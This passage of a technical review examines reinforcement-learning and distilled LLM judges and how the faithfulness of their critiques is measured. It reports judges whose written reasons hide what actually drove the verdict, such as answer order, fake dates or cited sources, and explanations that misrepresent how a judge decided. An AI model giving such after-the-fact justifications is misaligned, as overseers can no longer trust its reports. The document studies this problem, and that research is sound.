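| Search and information | 108 | 18.52% | 2.30 | 16.35 |
| Social and professional networking | 104 | 11.54% | 1.72 | 10.07 |
| Office productivity | 105 | 6.67% | −0.02 | 15.15 |

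The gain over supervised fine-tuning rises steadily with the share of reasoning questions. A straight line fits the five points with an $R^2$ of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit. But five points are very few, and most questions in every domain supposedly need no reasoning. The office domain has only seven that do.

The pattern also disappears when reinforcement learning is compared with the model before any judge training, because those gains tend to be smaller in domains with more reasoning. The pattern therefore reflects where supervised fine-tuning did badly. Supervised fine-tuning added 15.17 points to the untrained model in the office domain but only 3.60 in life utility. Reinforcement learning may have avoided a weakness of this particular supervised baseline without being especially good at reasoning-heavy questions.

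One of the published ratings is also wrong. The question asks for a solution to $x^3 - 4x^2 + 6x - 24 = 0$, and the two answers are $x = 2$ and $x = 0$. The rating is 3, which means the case needs no reasoning, and the explanation describes the calculation as straightforward and states that $x = 2$ is correct. But substituting 2 gives −20. The solution is $x = 4$, and all three human annotators marked the answers as a tie.

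The results for 35 questions associated with Wolfram Alpha, a mathematics tool, provide a little direct evidence for the claim. JudgeLRM judged 21 of them correctly (60.00 percent), and the supervised model judged 17 correctly (48.57 percent).

### The supervised baseline scored first

JudgeLRM writes a critique and then scores the answers. Its supervised baseline was trained on JudgeLM's data, which puts the scores before the explanation. In a published example, the baseline keeps this order.

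In this example, the user wants study notes on the history of the United States. One answer repeats vague sentences about a "tumultuous" history and gives the founding year as 1775. The other lists 14 dated events. All three human annotators preferred the list. The supervised model first outputs the scores "5,5." and then explains that both answers are relevant and accurate. JudgeLRM first criticizes the repetition and the wrong date, then scores the answers 2 and 9.

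The baseline gave its score before its explanation, and most of the text it learned to imitate was explanation, so much of its training went into sentences that couldn't influence the score. The experiment therefore changes both the training method and the order of the output. It shows that a judge trained by reinforcement learning to reason before scoring can beat a supervised judge that scores immediately, but not that reinforcement learning beats distillation from critiques that come before the verdict, as in Prometheus and Auto-J.

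The baseline might not have done better with the explanation first. Zhu and colleagues tried both orders with a 7-billion-parameter JudgeLM trained on 3,500 examples, and agreement with GPT-4 was 75.54 percent with the explanation first and 75.87 percent with the scores first. Putting the explanation first did make the judge more even-handed about position. The difference between its bias toward the first answer and its bias toward the second fell from 13.11 to 4.50 points.

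This suggests that the order alone may not explain JudgeLRM's lead. But Zhu and colleagues used an older model and far less data, and they measured agreement with GPT-4, on which the larger JudgeLRM had only a small lead. A fair test would fine-tune the same Qwen model on critiques that a teacher wrote before reaching a verdict, and compare it with JudgeLRM on human labels.

### J1: making the labels instead of collecting them

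Whitehouse and colleagues trained J1 from Meta's Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. Their 22,000 training pairs needed no human preference labels, because the way each pair was made determined which answer should win. For 5,000 mathematics problems, the losing answer reached the wrong result. For 17,000 ordinary chat requests, a language model altered the request and answered the altered version, and that response was used as the losing answer to the original request.

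The chat pairs may be easier to judge than real comparisons, because a judge can often identify the worse answer by noticing that it answers a slightly different question. That is a sound reason to reject an answer, but such pairs give the judge little practice in weighing two answers that both address the request.

J1 receives a reward of 1 for a correct verdict and 0 otherwise. Whitehouse and colleagues also tried a stricter reward, given only when the judge is right in both orders of the answers. A judge that always picks the first answer averages 0.5 under the simple reward and 0 under the strict one. For the smaller J1, the strict reward raised the share of JudgeBench pairs judged correctly in both orders from 42.0 to 45.4 percent. The strict reward therefore discourages choosing an answer by its position, but it still doesn't check the critique.

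The closest comparison is with EvalPlanner, an earlier judge trained on the same pairs with direct preference optimization. J1 scored higher on Preference Proxy Evaluations, a large benchmark, by 59.8 to 54.1 percent at the smaller model size and 69.6 to 67.9 percent at the larger. On RewardBench, the larger EvalPlanner scored slightly higher than J1, by 93.8 to 93.3.

Whitehouse and colleagues also compared J1 with versions of the same Llama models that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on 800,000 reasoning traces from its large reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1. On JudgeBench, the larger J1 got 60.0 percent of pairs right and the distilled model got 46.0 percent, less than the original Llama's 48.6. This is limited evidence against distillation, because the traces taught general reasoning, whereas J1 was trained specifically on judging. J1's lead was about as large on FollowBenchEval, a test of detailed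 instructions, but no more than 6.4 points on the other four tests, and only 0.2 points on human preferences.

During training, J1 learned to list criteria, write its own reference answer and recheck the answers it was judging, although the rewards were not directly based on any of these habits. This fits the argument for indirect selection. A reference answer to a mathematics problem helps the judge find the correct verdict, so judgments that contain one should be correct more often.

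### The Reward Reasoning Model: the same data without the reasoning

The judges in *Reward Reasoning Model*, called RRMs, learned from about 420,000 preference pairs. Some came from existing datasets, GPT-4o labelled another 80,000, and a program that checks final answers labelled many of the rest. The reinforcement learning needed no written critiques, but the models with 7 and 32 billion parameters started from Qwen models already trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning traces, so their training still included distillation. RM-R1 adds a distillation stage specifically for judging.

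An RRM receives a reward of +1 for a correct verdict and −1 for a wrong one. This has almost the same effect as J1's rewards of 1 and 0, because GRPO standardizes the rewards. In the ocean example, the mean would be 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.968, which again gives advantages of +0.77 and −1.29.

This also casts doubt on an experiment with J1, in which Whitehouse and colleagues added a negative reward for wrong verdicts. Accuracy rose by 2.9 points on JudgeBench and fell by 6.3 on FollowBenchEval. If they standardized the rewards in the usual way, adding the negative reward should have had little effect. JudgeBench contains only 350 pairs and FollowBenchEval only 205, so the differences may be mostly noise.

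The most useful experiment with RRMs compares them with DirectJudge, which is trained from the same starting models on the same data but gives its verdict without writing reasoning. The table shows accuracy on RewardBench's four categories. "Hard chat" contains pairs of chat responses that are difficult to tell apart.

| Judge | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DirectJudge, 7 billion | 86.0 | 69.7 | 85.5 | 79.5 |
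| RRM, 7 billion | 87.7 | 70.4 | 80.7 | 90.0 |
| DirectJudge, 32 billion | 96.1 | 85.1 | 89.5 | 90.9 |
| RRM, 32 billion | 94.7 | 81.1 | 90.7 | 98.3 |

Writing before the verdict improved results on reasoning questions by 10.5 points for the smaller model and 7.4 for the larger. Results elsewhere were mixed, and on hard chat the larger DirectJudge scored 4 points higher. Rewarding correct verdicts is therefore a clear way to improve critiques of mathematics and code. For chat and safety, the judge can usually do about as well without a critique, so the reward favours good critiques less strongly. An RRM might still rely on its critique in those categories, since a judge may use written reasoning even when it doesn't need it.

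Reinforcement learning also changed how the judges wrote. *Reward Reasoning Model* counts words such as "wait" and "alternatively" as signs of different reasoning habits. Signs of self-checking appeared in 63.28 percent of the larger RRM's outputs, up from 52.75 percent for its starting model, and signs of breaking a problem into parts fell from 16.86 to 8.40 percent. These counts measure only vocabulary, and a judge can write "wait" without reconsidering anything.

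One published example, which is abridged, shows that a self-checking style can reveal little about a verdict. The judge has to decide whether a question calls for exponentiation or multiplication. It first concludes from the notation that exponentiation is more likely, which favours the first answer. After raising several more doubts, it leans toward multiplication and chooses the second. In its final explanation, the judge writes that the second answer "correctly interpreted it as multiplication" and doesn't mention its earlier conclusion, so the explanation alone gives a misleading impression of how firmly it had decided.

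The larger RRM also provides a real example of similar accuracy with very different critiques. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared it with Qwen3-14B, a general-purpose model, on HelpSteer3, a set of human preferences. The RRM picked the preferred answer 74.7 percent of the time and Qwen3-14B 74.1 percent. The study then used Google's Gemini 3 Pro to check whether the critiques behind the correct verdicts gave the main reasons found in a reference judgment. The critiques missed those reasons for 59.0 percent of the RRM's correct verdicts and 40.0 percent of Qwen3-14B's. Because the two models differ in size and earlier training, this doesn't establish that the verdict reward made the RRM's critiques worse. Testing that would require comparing the same model before and after training.

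## What makes a judge's critique faithful, and how is it measured?

When Lai and colleagues compared the larger RRM with Qwen3-14B, they checked whether each critique gave good reasons for the verdict, but not whether those reasons produced it. A judge can give good reasons that did not affect its decision, or accurately report a bad reason that did. Papers on judges use words like faithfulness, fidelity and consistency for at least five different properties, and a critique can have some of these properties without the others.

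In an invented example, a judge always picks whichever answer it sees first. A customer wants an email of at most 80 words requesting a refund for a cancelled train. Answer A has 74 words and gives the booking number. Answer B has 112 words and leaves the number out. The judge sees A first, picks it, and writes: "A keeps to the word limit and gives the booking number. B does neither." Everything in the critique is true, but the judge picked A because it came first.

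| Property | Test | Result for the refund critique |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict support: the verdict follows from the critique | Show someone only the critique and have them guess the verdict | Pass: they guess A |
| Causal dependence: changing the critique changes the verdict | Substitute a critique that credits B with both merits | Fail: the verdict stays A |
| Evidence sensitivity: the critique changes when the relevant facts change | Delete the booking number from A | Pass: the new critique no longer credits A with it |
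| Reason agreement: the reasons overlap with a reference | Compare them with a human expert's reasons | Pass: the expert gave the same two |
| Disclosure: the critique admits influences such as order or length | Swap the answers | Fail: the verdict becomes B, and neither critique mentions order |

The critique passes three tests, although neither of its reasons produced the verdict.

### Verdict support

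*PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people can recover a verdict from the critique alone. Its benchmark has 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages. For each pair, a human annotator chose the better answer, or a tie, on five criteria, including truthfulness and overall quality, and wrote down the reasons. Twelve general-purpose models then judged the same pairs.

Annotators read 390 of the models' critiques without seeing the request or the answers, and named the preference each critique expressed. When the judge's verdict disagreed with the human label, annotators recovered the judge's verdict from 87 percent of the critiques and the human label from 2 percent. Most of the rest were unclear. As a control, the annotators read 75 critiques written by people and recovered the human label from 99 percent.

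So when a judge reaches a wrong verdict, its critique usually supports that verdict, and agreement between the two doesn't show that the reasons are correct. If the refund judge had written that B keeps to the limit and A doesn't, its critique would have been false but would still have supported a verdict of B.

Part of this result could be trivial, because a critique that ends with "so B is better" reveals the verdict regardless of its reasons. Mikhailov and colleagues checked this with a natural language inference model, which estimates whether one text implies another. After they masked explicit statements of preference, the model still classified 59.0 percent of the critiques as implying the judge's wrong verdict and 22.5 percent as implying the human label. The reasons themselves therefore often implied the wrong verdict.

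Automated checks like this one are less reliable than human readers. Annotators recovered the wrong verdict from 87 percent of the critiques, while the inference model recovered it from only 70 percent of the same set. *C2-Faith* (2026) similarly questions whether language models used as auditors can distinguish reasoning that supports an answer from reasoning that merely sounds plausible.

Judges sometimes fail this test. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) had judges assess claims on which the evidence conflicts. The judges listed the evidence on each side and then gave a verdict, which could favour neither side. When they chose a side, their lists usually included evidence for the other. This was less common for two open-weight judges, at 27 of 58 cases and 13 of 37. A list with evidence on both sides doesn't explain a one-sided verdict, though the verdict may still be correct.

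### Causal dependence

Nobody can tell from a critique alone whether the judge used it to reach its verdict. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) argues that reward models that grade reasoning can't distinguish genuine reasoning from a justification invented afterwards, because they receive only the text. Testing whether a critique affected the verdict requires cutting it short or altering it, then checking whether the verdict changes. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026), which studies reasoning models in general, separately measures whether the written reasoning is sufficient to reach the answer and whether the model actually used it.

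In the notation of the previous section, $z$ is the question with its two answers, $c$ the original critique and $c'$ the altered one. One way to measure the dependence of verdict $v$ is

$$D = \pi(v \mid z, c) - \pi(v \mid z, c').$$

Suppose the refund judge gives A a probability of 0.97 after its own critique and 0.95 after one that favours B. Then $D$ is only 0.02. If the second probability were 0.10 instead, $D$ would be 0.87, and the critique would clearly affect the verdict.

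A large $D$ can still mislead, because the judge may copy a conclusion such as "so B is better" from the end of the substituted critique, as Prometheus can copy the score from the last sentence of its critique. The test should therefore remove such conclusions. Even then, the judge may have made its choice before writing the reasons.

*Reasoning or Rationalization?* (2026) found that a fact-checking model called LLaDA settled on a verdict within the first few steps of writing, yet that verdict still depended strongly on the quality of the justification. LLaDA is a diffusion language model, which fills in a whole text over several steps instead of writing from left to right, so researchers can fix the verdict and have it write the justification, or the reverse. When they forced a wrong verdict, LLaDA justified the correct answer instead in 44 percent of cases. Most judges write from left to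 right, so these numbers may not apply to them, but the experiment shows that a verdict reached early can still depend causally on its justification.

A small $D$ is ambiguous too. The altered critique claims that B gives the booking number, but a careful judge could check B, see that it doesn't, and still choose A. The refund judge still chooses A because A came first. The test can't distinguish these two judges unless the researcher also changes the answers or their order.

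Comparing a judge's accuracy with and without critiques is a weaker measure of faithfulness. In PRIMEAPE, asking for reasons raised the judges' average agreement with people (macro-F1, which gives equal weight to A, B and ties) by 1.4 points when they assessed all five criteria at once, and lowered it by 1.5 points when they assessed each criterion separately. An average change near zero could mean that the critiques did nothing, or that they corrected some verdicts and made others wrong.

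### What happens when the verdict comes first?

*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared judges that give the verdict before the critique with judges that give it after the critique and judges that give only a verdict. The judges checked answers to medical and scientific questions against lists of criteria, and their verdicts were the reward for training small policies with GRPO.

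Policies trained with verdict-first judges had the best mean score, or tied for it, in 12 of 16 settings, each a combination of a policy, a judge and a test set. These included all eight settings with the weaker judge, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, but only four of the eight with the stronger GPT-OSS-20B. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a weak judge may write an inaccurate critique that then misleads its verdict. If so, the critique does influence the verdict, but makes it less accurate.

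The scores only partly fit this explanation. For one policy trained with the weaker judge, the score on a science test was 0.302 with the critique first, 0.340 with no critique and 0.346 with the verdict first. Nearly all of the gain came from removing the critique, as the explanation predicts. For the other policy, the scores on a different science test were 0.558, 0.553 and 0.572, so removing the critique didn't help. A critique written after the verdict can't improve it, so the likely reasons that verdict-first scores were higher than no-critique scores are the different prompts or chance variation between training runs.

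The study also had a larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, audit how well the critiques supported their verdicts. In seven of eight settings, the auditor found that critiques written after the verdict were more consistent with it than those written before, even though the later critiques could not have influenced the verdict. A judge that has already given its verdict can choose reasons that fit it, whereas one that writes its critique first may list reasons on both sides.

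### Evidence sensitivity and planted errors

To test evidence sensitivity, researchers change a relevant fact in one answer, leave everything else the same, and check whether the critique changes to match. The refund judge passes because it reads the emails and describes them correctly, even though its verdict doesn't depend on what they say. The test therefore shows whether a critique depends on the answers, but not whether it explains the verdict.

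A common way to measure faithfulness is to plant an error in an answer, so that researchers know what a good critique should mention. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, built 2,092 pairs of answers to questions in medicine, law, mathematics and other fields. GPT-4o expanded each correct answer into a short explanation and wrote a flawed counterpart with one of four errors: an invented fact, a reversed logical step, an exaggerated claim or a missing qualification. When a judge chose the correct answer, another model checked whether the judge's critique identified the relevant error or point of comparison.

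On 245 hard pairs, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash were about equally good at rejecting answers with invented facts, at 73.2 and 76.3 percent. But 83.3 percent of Pro's critiques passed the check, compared with 44.4 percent of Flash's. This gap may not be real, because the samples of critiques were very small, with 95 percent confidence intervals of 50 to 100 percent for Pro and 11 to 78 percent for Flash.

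Checking critiques only when the verdict is correct can also make a poor judge look good. GPT-4o-mini's critiques passed 75.0 percent of the time under this check, but only about 27 percent of its verdicts on the hard pairs were correct. Li and colleagues therefore multiply the two rates to estimate how often a judge gets both the verdict and the reason right. The estimate is 20.3 percent of pairs for GPT-4o-mini and 76.9 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

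The checking model agreed with a human annotator on 91.7 percent of 120 critiques. It erred only by rejecting critiques that the human accepted, mostly ones about missing qualifications, so the true pass rates are probably somewhat higher.

A judge could catch many planted errors by flagging everything. *EngTrace* (2025), a benchmark of engineering problems, guards against this by showing the judge the same step with and without the error, separately. The judge gets credit only if it flags the flawed version and not the correct one. Half of the 120 planted errors were wrong digits, and half were conceptual mistakes, such as a misstated rule. Under this standard, four judges each labelled at most about a third of the conceptual mistakes as errors.

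A critique that names the planted error may still not fully explain the verdict. In *Tampered ML* (2026), judges compared an original machine-learning experiment with a version that contained a planted flaw, once in each order. Sometimes a judge chose the original in one order but not the other. In such cases, the more capable models named the flaw, at least in outline, more than 86 percent of the time when they chose the original, and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 did so 92.0 percent of the time.

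These judges' reasons may have affected their verdicts, unlike the refund judge's. Perhaps the judges detected the flaw in one order but missed it in the other, and chose accordingly. The critique would then give the immediate reason for the verdict but omit the effect of order.

### Reason agreement: rationale consistency

Rationale consistency is the share of a human expert's reasons that the judge also gives. Wang and colleagues introduced it in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*. They used GPT-5 to split experts' written comments into separate points and drop the vague ones. They kept pairs with three to seven points. The judge lists a fixed number of reasons, such as its top five, before its verdict. Another model then scores how well each human reason $i$ matches each of the judge's reasons $j$, with $s_{ij}$ ranging from 0 (no match) to 1 (full match).

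Each reason can count in only one match. The method finds the one-to-one pairing $\pi$ with the highest total:

$$S = \max_{\pi} \sum_{(i,j)\in\pi} s_{ij}.$$

It then divides this total by the number of human reasons, $|H_k|$, for each comparison $k$, and averages over all $N$ comparisons:

$$\text{RC} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\frac{S_k}{|H_k|}.$$

In the refund example, the one-to-one rule means that "B ignores the customer's needs" can't count as a match for both the word limit and the missing booking number.

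The advertisements for Tips, where o3 and o3-mini both correctly chose answer B, show how the scoring works.

| Expert's reason | o3-mini | o3 |
|---|---|---|
| A never names the product | Missed | Found |
| A uses hashtags, which don't suit advertisements | Missed | Missed |
| A's advertisements exceed the limit | Missed | Found |
| B leaves out the idea of playing in advance | Missed | Found |
| Rationale consistency | 0/4 = 0 | 3/4 = 0.75 |

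o3-mini's critique faults A for not mentioning the limit, but the expert's point is about A's actual length.

The expert's last reason counts against B, the winning answer. A critique earns credit for mentioning it, regardless of how much it affected the decision. A critique that includes all four reasons could end in either verdict, so even a perfect score doesn't guarantee that the critique supports its verdict.

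The expert's list is also questionable. The user wrote only "count limit 100", which the expert took to mean 100 characters. Even on that reading, one of A's four advertisements fits, at 90 characters including hashtags. Using a different model to do the matching barely changes the scores ($R^2 = 0.983$ between two very different evaluators). This shows that the matching is repeatable, but it doesn't test whether the expert was right.

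### Reason agreement: spurious correctness

Spurious correctness, which Lai and colleagues introduced, is the share of correct verdicts whose critiques miss the reference reasons. Write $v_i$ for the judge's verdict on comparison $i$, $v_i^*$ for the correct one, and $m_i$ for the result of a check on the critique, with 1 for a match with the reference reasons and 0 for a miss. Then

$$\text{S-Corr} = \frac{\sum_i \mathbb{I}(v_i = v_i^* \text{ and } m_i = 0)}{\sum_i \mathbb{I}(v_i = v_i^*)},$$

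where $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. If a judge is right on 80 of 100 pairs and 20 of those critiques miss the main reasons, its spurious correctness is 20/80, or 25 percent.

In their example, a user froze during a presentation. Answer A offers sympathy and some advice, while answer B lectures the user about the amygdala. The judge correctly prefers A, but only because A uses bullet points. The reference reason is A's empathy, so the judge's correct choice counts as spurious.

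For two of the three datasets, Gemini 3 Pro wrote the reference reasons after being given the correct verdict, so they are label-conditioned critiques. For the third, HelpSteer3, it combined reviews from several people. It also decided whether each critique matched the reference reasons. When Gemini 3 Pro was itself tested as a judge, it had the lowest spurious correctness of any model, 5.6 percent on HelpSteer3 and 1.7 percent on RewardBench 2. This result may partly reflect agreement with its own earlier judgments.

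Both measures compare one text with another, and neither changes anything to see what the verdict depends on. The refund judge would have a rationale consistency of 2/2, and its critique wouldn't count as spurious, even though it chose A because A came first. If it had written "I chose A because it came first", the critique would be faithful but would fail both measures.

This matters especially for distilled judges. If a teacher gives the same reasons as human experts, distillation trains the student to copy the reasons that these measures reward. A student that does so will score well whether or not its verdict depends on those reasons. If the teacher also wrote the reference reasons, the student would have a further advantage.

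Agreement with human reasons still helps to find bad judgments. In PRIMEAPE, critiques of correct verdicts scored 36 to 39 percent on an automated measure of how much of the human reasoning they covered, compared with 21 to 23 percent for critiques of wrong verdicts. But people can omit valid reasons, so a judge that disagrees with one expert's reasons may have given a valid one that the expert left out. Human preferences can also be unstable. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, found that on complex tasks, people judged about a third of pairs inconsistently when the order changed.

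### Disclosure of other influences

A disclosure test changes something irrelevant, such as the order of the answers, and checks whether the verdict changes and whether the critique mentions the cause. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) attached invented dates to pairs of answers, labeling one as from 2025 and the other as from 1950, then swapped the labels without changing the answers. They tested six models on 100 pairs of factual explanations and 100 pairs of creative writing.

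When judging creative writing, Claude 3 Haiku shifted its choices by 71 percentage points toward the answer with the recent date, but its explanations never mentioned dates. When judging factual explanations, Alibaba's Qwen3-235B mentioned dates 57 percent of the time, and its choices still shifted by 32 points. It mentioned labels for the writer's ethnicity 46 percent of the time, though its choices shifted by only 3 points.

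These shifts are net differences, so verdicts that change in opposite directions cancel out. A shift of 3 points could hide a larger influence on individual pairs. The prompt also listed the choice before the reason, so the explanations probably came after the decision and couldn't have shaped it.

A model can mention an influence without admitting that it affected the answer. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025), which studies models that receive hints, notes that a model may repeat a hint in order to reject it. The study therefore counted only statements that the hint had affected the answer. These were hard to detect automatically, and human annotators judged only 36 percent of the cases flagged by the main detector to be genuine.

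A critique can accurately report the reason for a verdict even when that reason is a bad one. *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024) describes judges whose verdicts were biased towards answers with citations, even fake ones, and whose critiques disclosed this influence.

A judge's internal activations may show influences that its critique doesn't disclose. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) trained simple classifiers on four judges' activations just before the verdict. The classifiers could predict which verdicts would change when the answers were reordered, but the signal they used may not cause the change.

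### The causal framework: cue invariance

Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, combine tests of irrelevant influences in a causal framework. Let $X$ be the texts under judgment, $C$ an irrelevant cue such as a label, $r$ the verdict and $e$ the explanation. A judge is cue-invariant if

$$\Pr(r \mid X, C) = \Pr(r \mid X) \quad\text{and}\quad \mathbb{E}[\phi(e) \mid X, C] = \mathbb{E}[\phi(e) \mid X],$$

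where $\phi$ is any measurable feature of the explanation. In other words, changing the cue should affect neither the verdict nor, on average, what the explanation says.

The experiments compare summaries under five conditions. "Blind" shows no labels. "Truth" correctly labels each summary as written by a language model or a traditional program, and "Flip" swaps the labels. "Placebo" adds an official-looking badge that carries no information. "Reveal-After" starts with the swapped labels and then shows the true ones. In most experiments, both summaries were really paraphrases by the same language model, so there was little substantive reason to prefer either one.

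With an ordinary prompt, five small judges changed their verdicts in 76 to 85 percent of cases after the true labels appeared. In another test, Tapwal and colleagues padded one summary with redundant text, which moved 4 to 11 percent of verdicts toward that summary. Between 30 and 55 percent of the explanations used language that fitted this cue. Prompting the judge to assess accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency raised these figures to 9 to 14 percent of verdicts and 48 to 70 percent of explanations. A list of criteria can evidently give a judge more ways to justify a bias.

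A stricter procedure worked better. The judge first quoted evidence on each criterion, then scored the summaries using only those notes, which it left unchanged. With this procedure, padding changed at most 2 percent of verdicts, and only 5 to 22 percent changed after the true labels appeared. The procedure also led judges to declare many more ties, which was usually appropriate for paraphrases but might be a drawback when one answer is slightly better.

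Some of the framework's measures need careful interpretation. One divides the shift in verdicts toward the answer the label favours by the total shift, so a judge gets the worst possible score even if only two verdicts in a hundred change, as long as both follow the label. Another measures how much an explanation changes when the verdict stays the same, on a scale where identical texts score 0 and unrelated ones should score about 0.5. Changing the labels reportedly produced scores of 0.75 to 0.81, which would make the explanations closer to opposites than to unrelated texts. That seems implausible for two explanations of the same verdict, so these figures may use a different scale.

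The paper's formal definition of a faithful explanation also conflicts with causal dependence. It requires that the explanation add no information about the verdict once the texts are known. Suppose a judge sometimes focuses on the word limit and sometimes on tone, and bases its verdict on whichever it wrote about. Its explanations would then help predict its verdicts, so the definition would class them as unfaithful even though the judge used them.

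The experiments instead test cue invariance, which Tapwal and colleagues describe as necessary but not sufficient for reliable explanations. The refund judge would pass this test because it would ignore a label saying that a human or a language model had written the email, and its critique would stay the same. But it would still be choosing whichever answer came first.

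## Does copying a teacher's critiques disconnect them from the student's verdict?

A critique explains a verdict only if two links hold. The facts in the answers have to shape the critique, and the critique has to shape the verdict. There are three arguments that distillation weakens one link or the other:

- The verdict is such a small part of the training text that the student may hardly learn to derive it from the critique.
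- The teacher may criticize errors that the student can't detect, so the student learns how often to allege errors instead of when.
- A teacher that already knew the correct verdict may show the student how to argue for a conclusion instead of how to reach one.

Few experiments test these arguments on judges. Most of the evidence comes from question answering, where a model writes out its reasoning and then picks an answer.

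### A one-token verdict after a 300-token critique

A student could learn to write critiques like its teacher's long before it learns to give the same verdicts, because ordinary fine-tuning gives every token the same weight. If a critique has 300 tokens and the verdict has one, the verdict gets about 0.3 percent of the weight. Suppose the student starts by giving the correct verdict a probability of 0.5. Raising that to 0.9 lowers the loss by $\ln(0.9/0.5)$, or about 0.59. Making each of the 300 critique tokens just 0.2 percent more probable lowers the loss by the same amount.

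But this argument is about how quickly the student learns the verdict, not whether it bases the verdict on the critique. A hundred thousand examples still contain a hundred thousand verdicts, and the easiest way to predict most of them is to read the critique. Prometheus only has to copy the score from the critique's last sentence. The 0.3 percent figure also leaves out critique tokens that indicate whether the judgment will be favorable, such as the first word of praise or blame. A tiny share of the loss might produce a poor judge, but it wouldn't train the judge to ignore its critique.

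A student's critiques can become disconnected from its verdict only if the student has another way to predict the verdict. *SCOTT* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) described this problem for question answering. If a regularity in the dataset makes the answer predictable from the question alone, a student can learn to answer from the question and treat the written reasoning as a separate task. A judge's shortcut would be to predict the verdict directly from the two answers, without using the critique.

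Judges do seem to have such shortcuts. Huang, Qu and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation*, used the judges' own training data to train classifiers that output a score or a choice without writing a critique. On Prometheus's test set, the scores from a classifier built on the language model Vicuna had a correlation with the target scores of 0.846 on familiar rubrics and 0.831 on new ones, compared with 0.864 and 0.869 for Prometheus itself. A classifier built on DeBERTa, a much smaller model, reached 0.835 and 0.813.

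This weakens the earlier evidence that Prometheus needs its critiques. Kim and colleagues' score-only version fell to 0.673 on new rubrics, but Huang and colleagues' classifiers avoided most of that loss.

In *Beyond Scores*, Vasava and Jiang (2026) examined this route inside two distilled judges, Themis and the 7-billion-parameter Prometheus 2. They planted errors in news summaries, such as a wrong name or a wrong tense, and prompted the judges to give a rating immediately. They then reran each judge on the flawed summary, replacing some of its internal activations with those from its run on the correct summary, to see which ones restored the original rating.

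In both judges, the error first registered at the altered words, and the middle layers carried that information to the position where the judge gives its rating. The rating became readable at layer 25 of 32 in Prometheus 2 and layer 26 in Themis. So Prometheus 2 can turn an error into a lower rating without writing about it. Llama-3-8B, which Themis was built from, already had much the same pathway before judge training. Vasava and Jiang kept only the pairs where the rating changed, so their results show how an error changes the rating but not how often it does.

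Such a judge may still use its critique when it writes one. Testing this requires changing the critique and checking whether the verdict changes. *SCOTT* ran this kind of test for question answering.

### Students that ignored their own reasoning

The teacher in *SCOTT* was GPT-NeoX, with 20 billion parameters, and the students were T5 models with 3 billion. The teacher received each question with its correct answer and wrote reasoning to support that answer. The students learned to write the reasoning before the answer. Wang and colleagues then replaced half the tokens in a student's own reasoning with random ones and had the student answer again.

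Students that had learned from reasoning written by people gave answers that depended little on the reasoning they had just generated. Replacing half of that reasoning lowered their accuracy on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, by as little as 1.1 percentage points. However, these students had no stronger model to copy, so this result isn't about distillation. Students that copied GPT-NeoX were more sensitive to the replacement.

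Their sensitivity also depended on the quality of the teacher's reasoning. When asked whether someone with back pain would enjoy picking strawberries, the teacher, under ordinary generation, began, "The back is a part of the body. The back is not a fruit," and then concluded that the person would not. A student can't learn how to derive the answer from that reasoning. Human annotators found that only 48 percent of a sample of explanations generated this way supported the teacher's answers.

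Wang and colleagues raised this to 63 percent by favouring words that were more likely given the correct answer than given a wrong one. Students trained on the improved explanations depended more on their own reasoning.

The second remedy attacks the shortcut directly. The teacher writes reasoning $r'$ for a wrong answer $a'$, and the student learns to give that wrong answer after reading it:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{counterfactual}} = -\log p(a' \mid q, r').$$

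The question $q$ now appears with two different answers, so a student that uses only the question can't predict both. The loss covers only the answer, so long reasoning no longer outweighs it. A label identifies which kind of example the student is seeing. This training made the student's answers depend even more on its reasoning, while accuracy stayed about the same. Larger students were more accurate but less faithful, presumably because they could answer more questions without the reasoning.

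The remedy would be riskier for a judge because a judge can check a critique against the answers it is given, whereas everyday knowledge questions don't contain the facts needed to settle them. Suppose the counterfactual critique claims that email B gives the booking number when it doesn't. Training the judge to choose B would make the verdict depend on the critique, but would also teach the judge not to check the critique against the emails.

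### Errors that the student cannot see

Suppose that the teacher criticizes 70 percent of the long answers in the training data for factual errors, and that it is always right. The student doesn't know the facts. When it reaches the point where the teacher would either allege an error or not, it can only choose a probability $q$ for the allegation. Its average loss there is

$$L(q) = -0.7 \ln q - 0.3 \ln (1-q).$$

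This is 0.69 when $q$ is 0.5, and 3.2 when the student almost never alleges an error ($q$ = 0.01). The minimum is 0.61, at $q$ = 0.7. Training therefore pushes the student to allege factual errors in 70 percent of long answers, whether or not they contain any. If new answers have errors at the same rate, the student will falsely allege errors in 21 percent of all long answers and miss real errors in another 21 percent.

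The verdict could still depend on such a critique, even though the critique itself would be a guess. In the training data, the errors that critiques pointed out were real and counted against the answer, so the student learns to mark down any answer it has just said contains an error. In the terms of the previous section, the judge would show causal dependence without evidence sensitivity.

Distilled judges miss factual errors that a stronger model catches. Huang and colleagues tested them on HaluEval, a benchmark for detecting invented information in text.

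| Model | Question answering | Summaries | Dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prometheus, 7 billion | 47.9% | 44.5% | 51.0% |
| Auto-J | 58.3% | 53.1% | 63.1% |
| GPT-4 (late 2023) | 72.5% | 72.0% | 84.5% |

Prometheus did about as well as guessing. Asking either judge specifically about factual accuracy made little difference, which suggests that both had partly lost the ability to follow new instructions.

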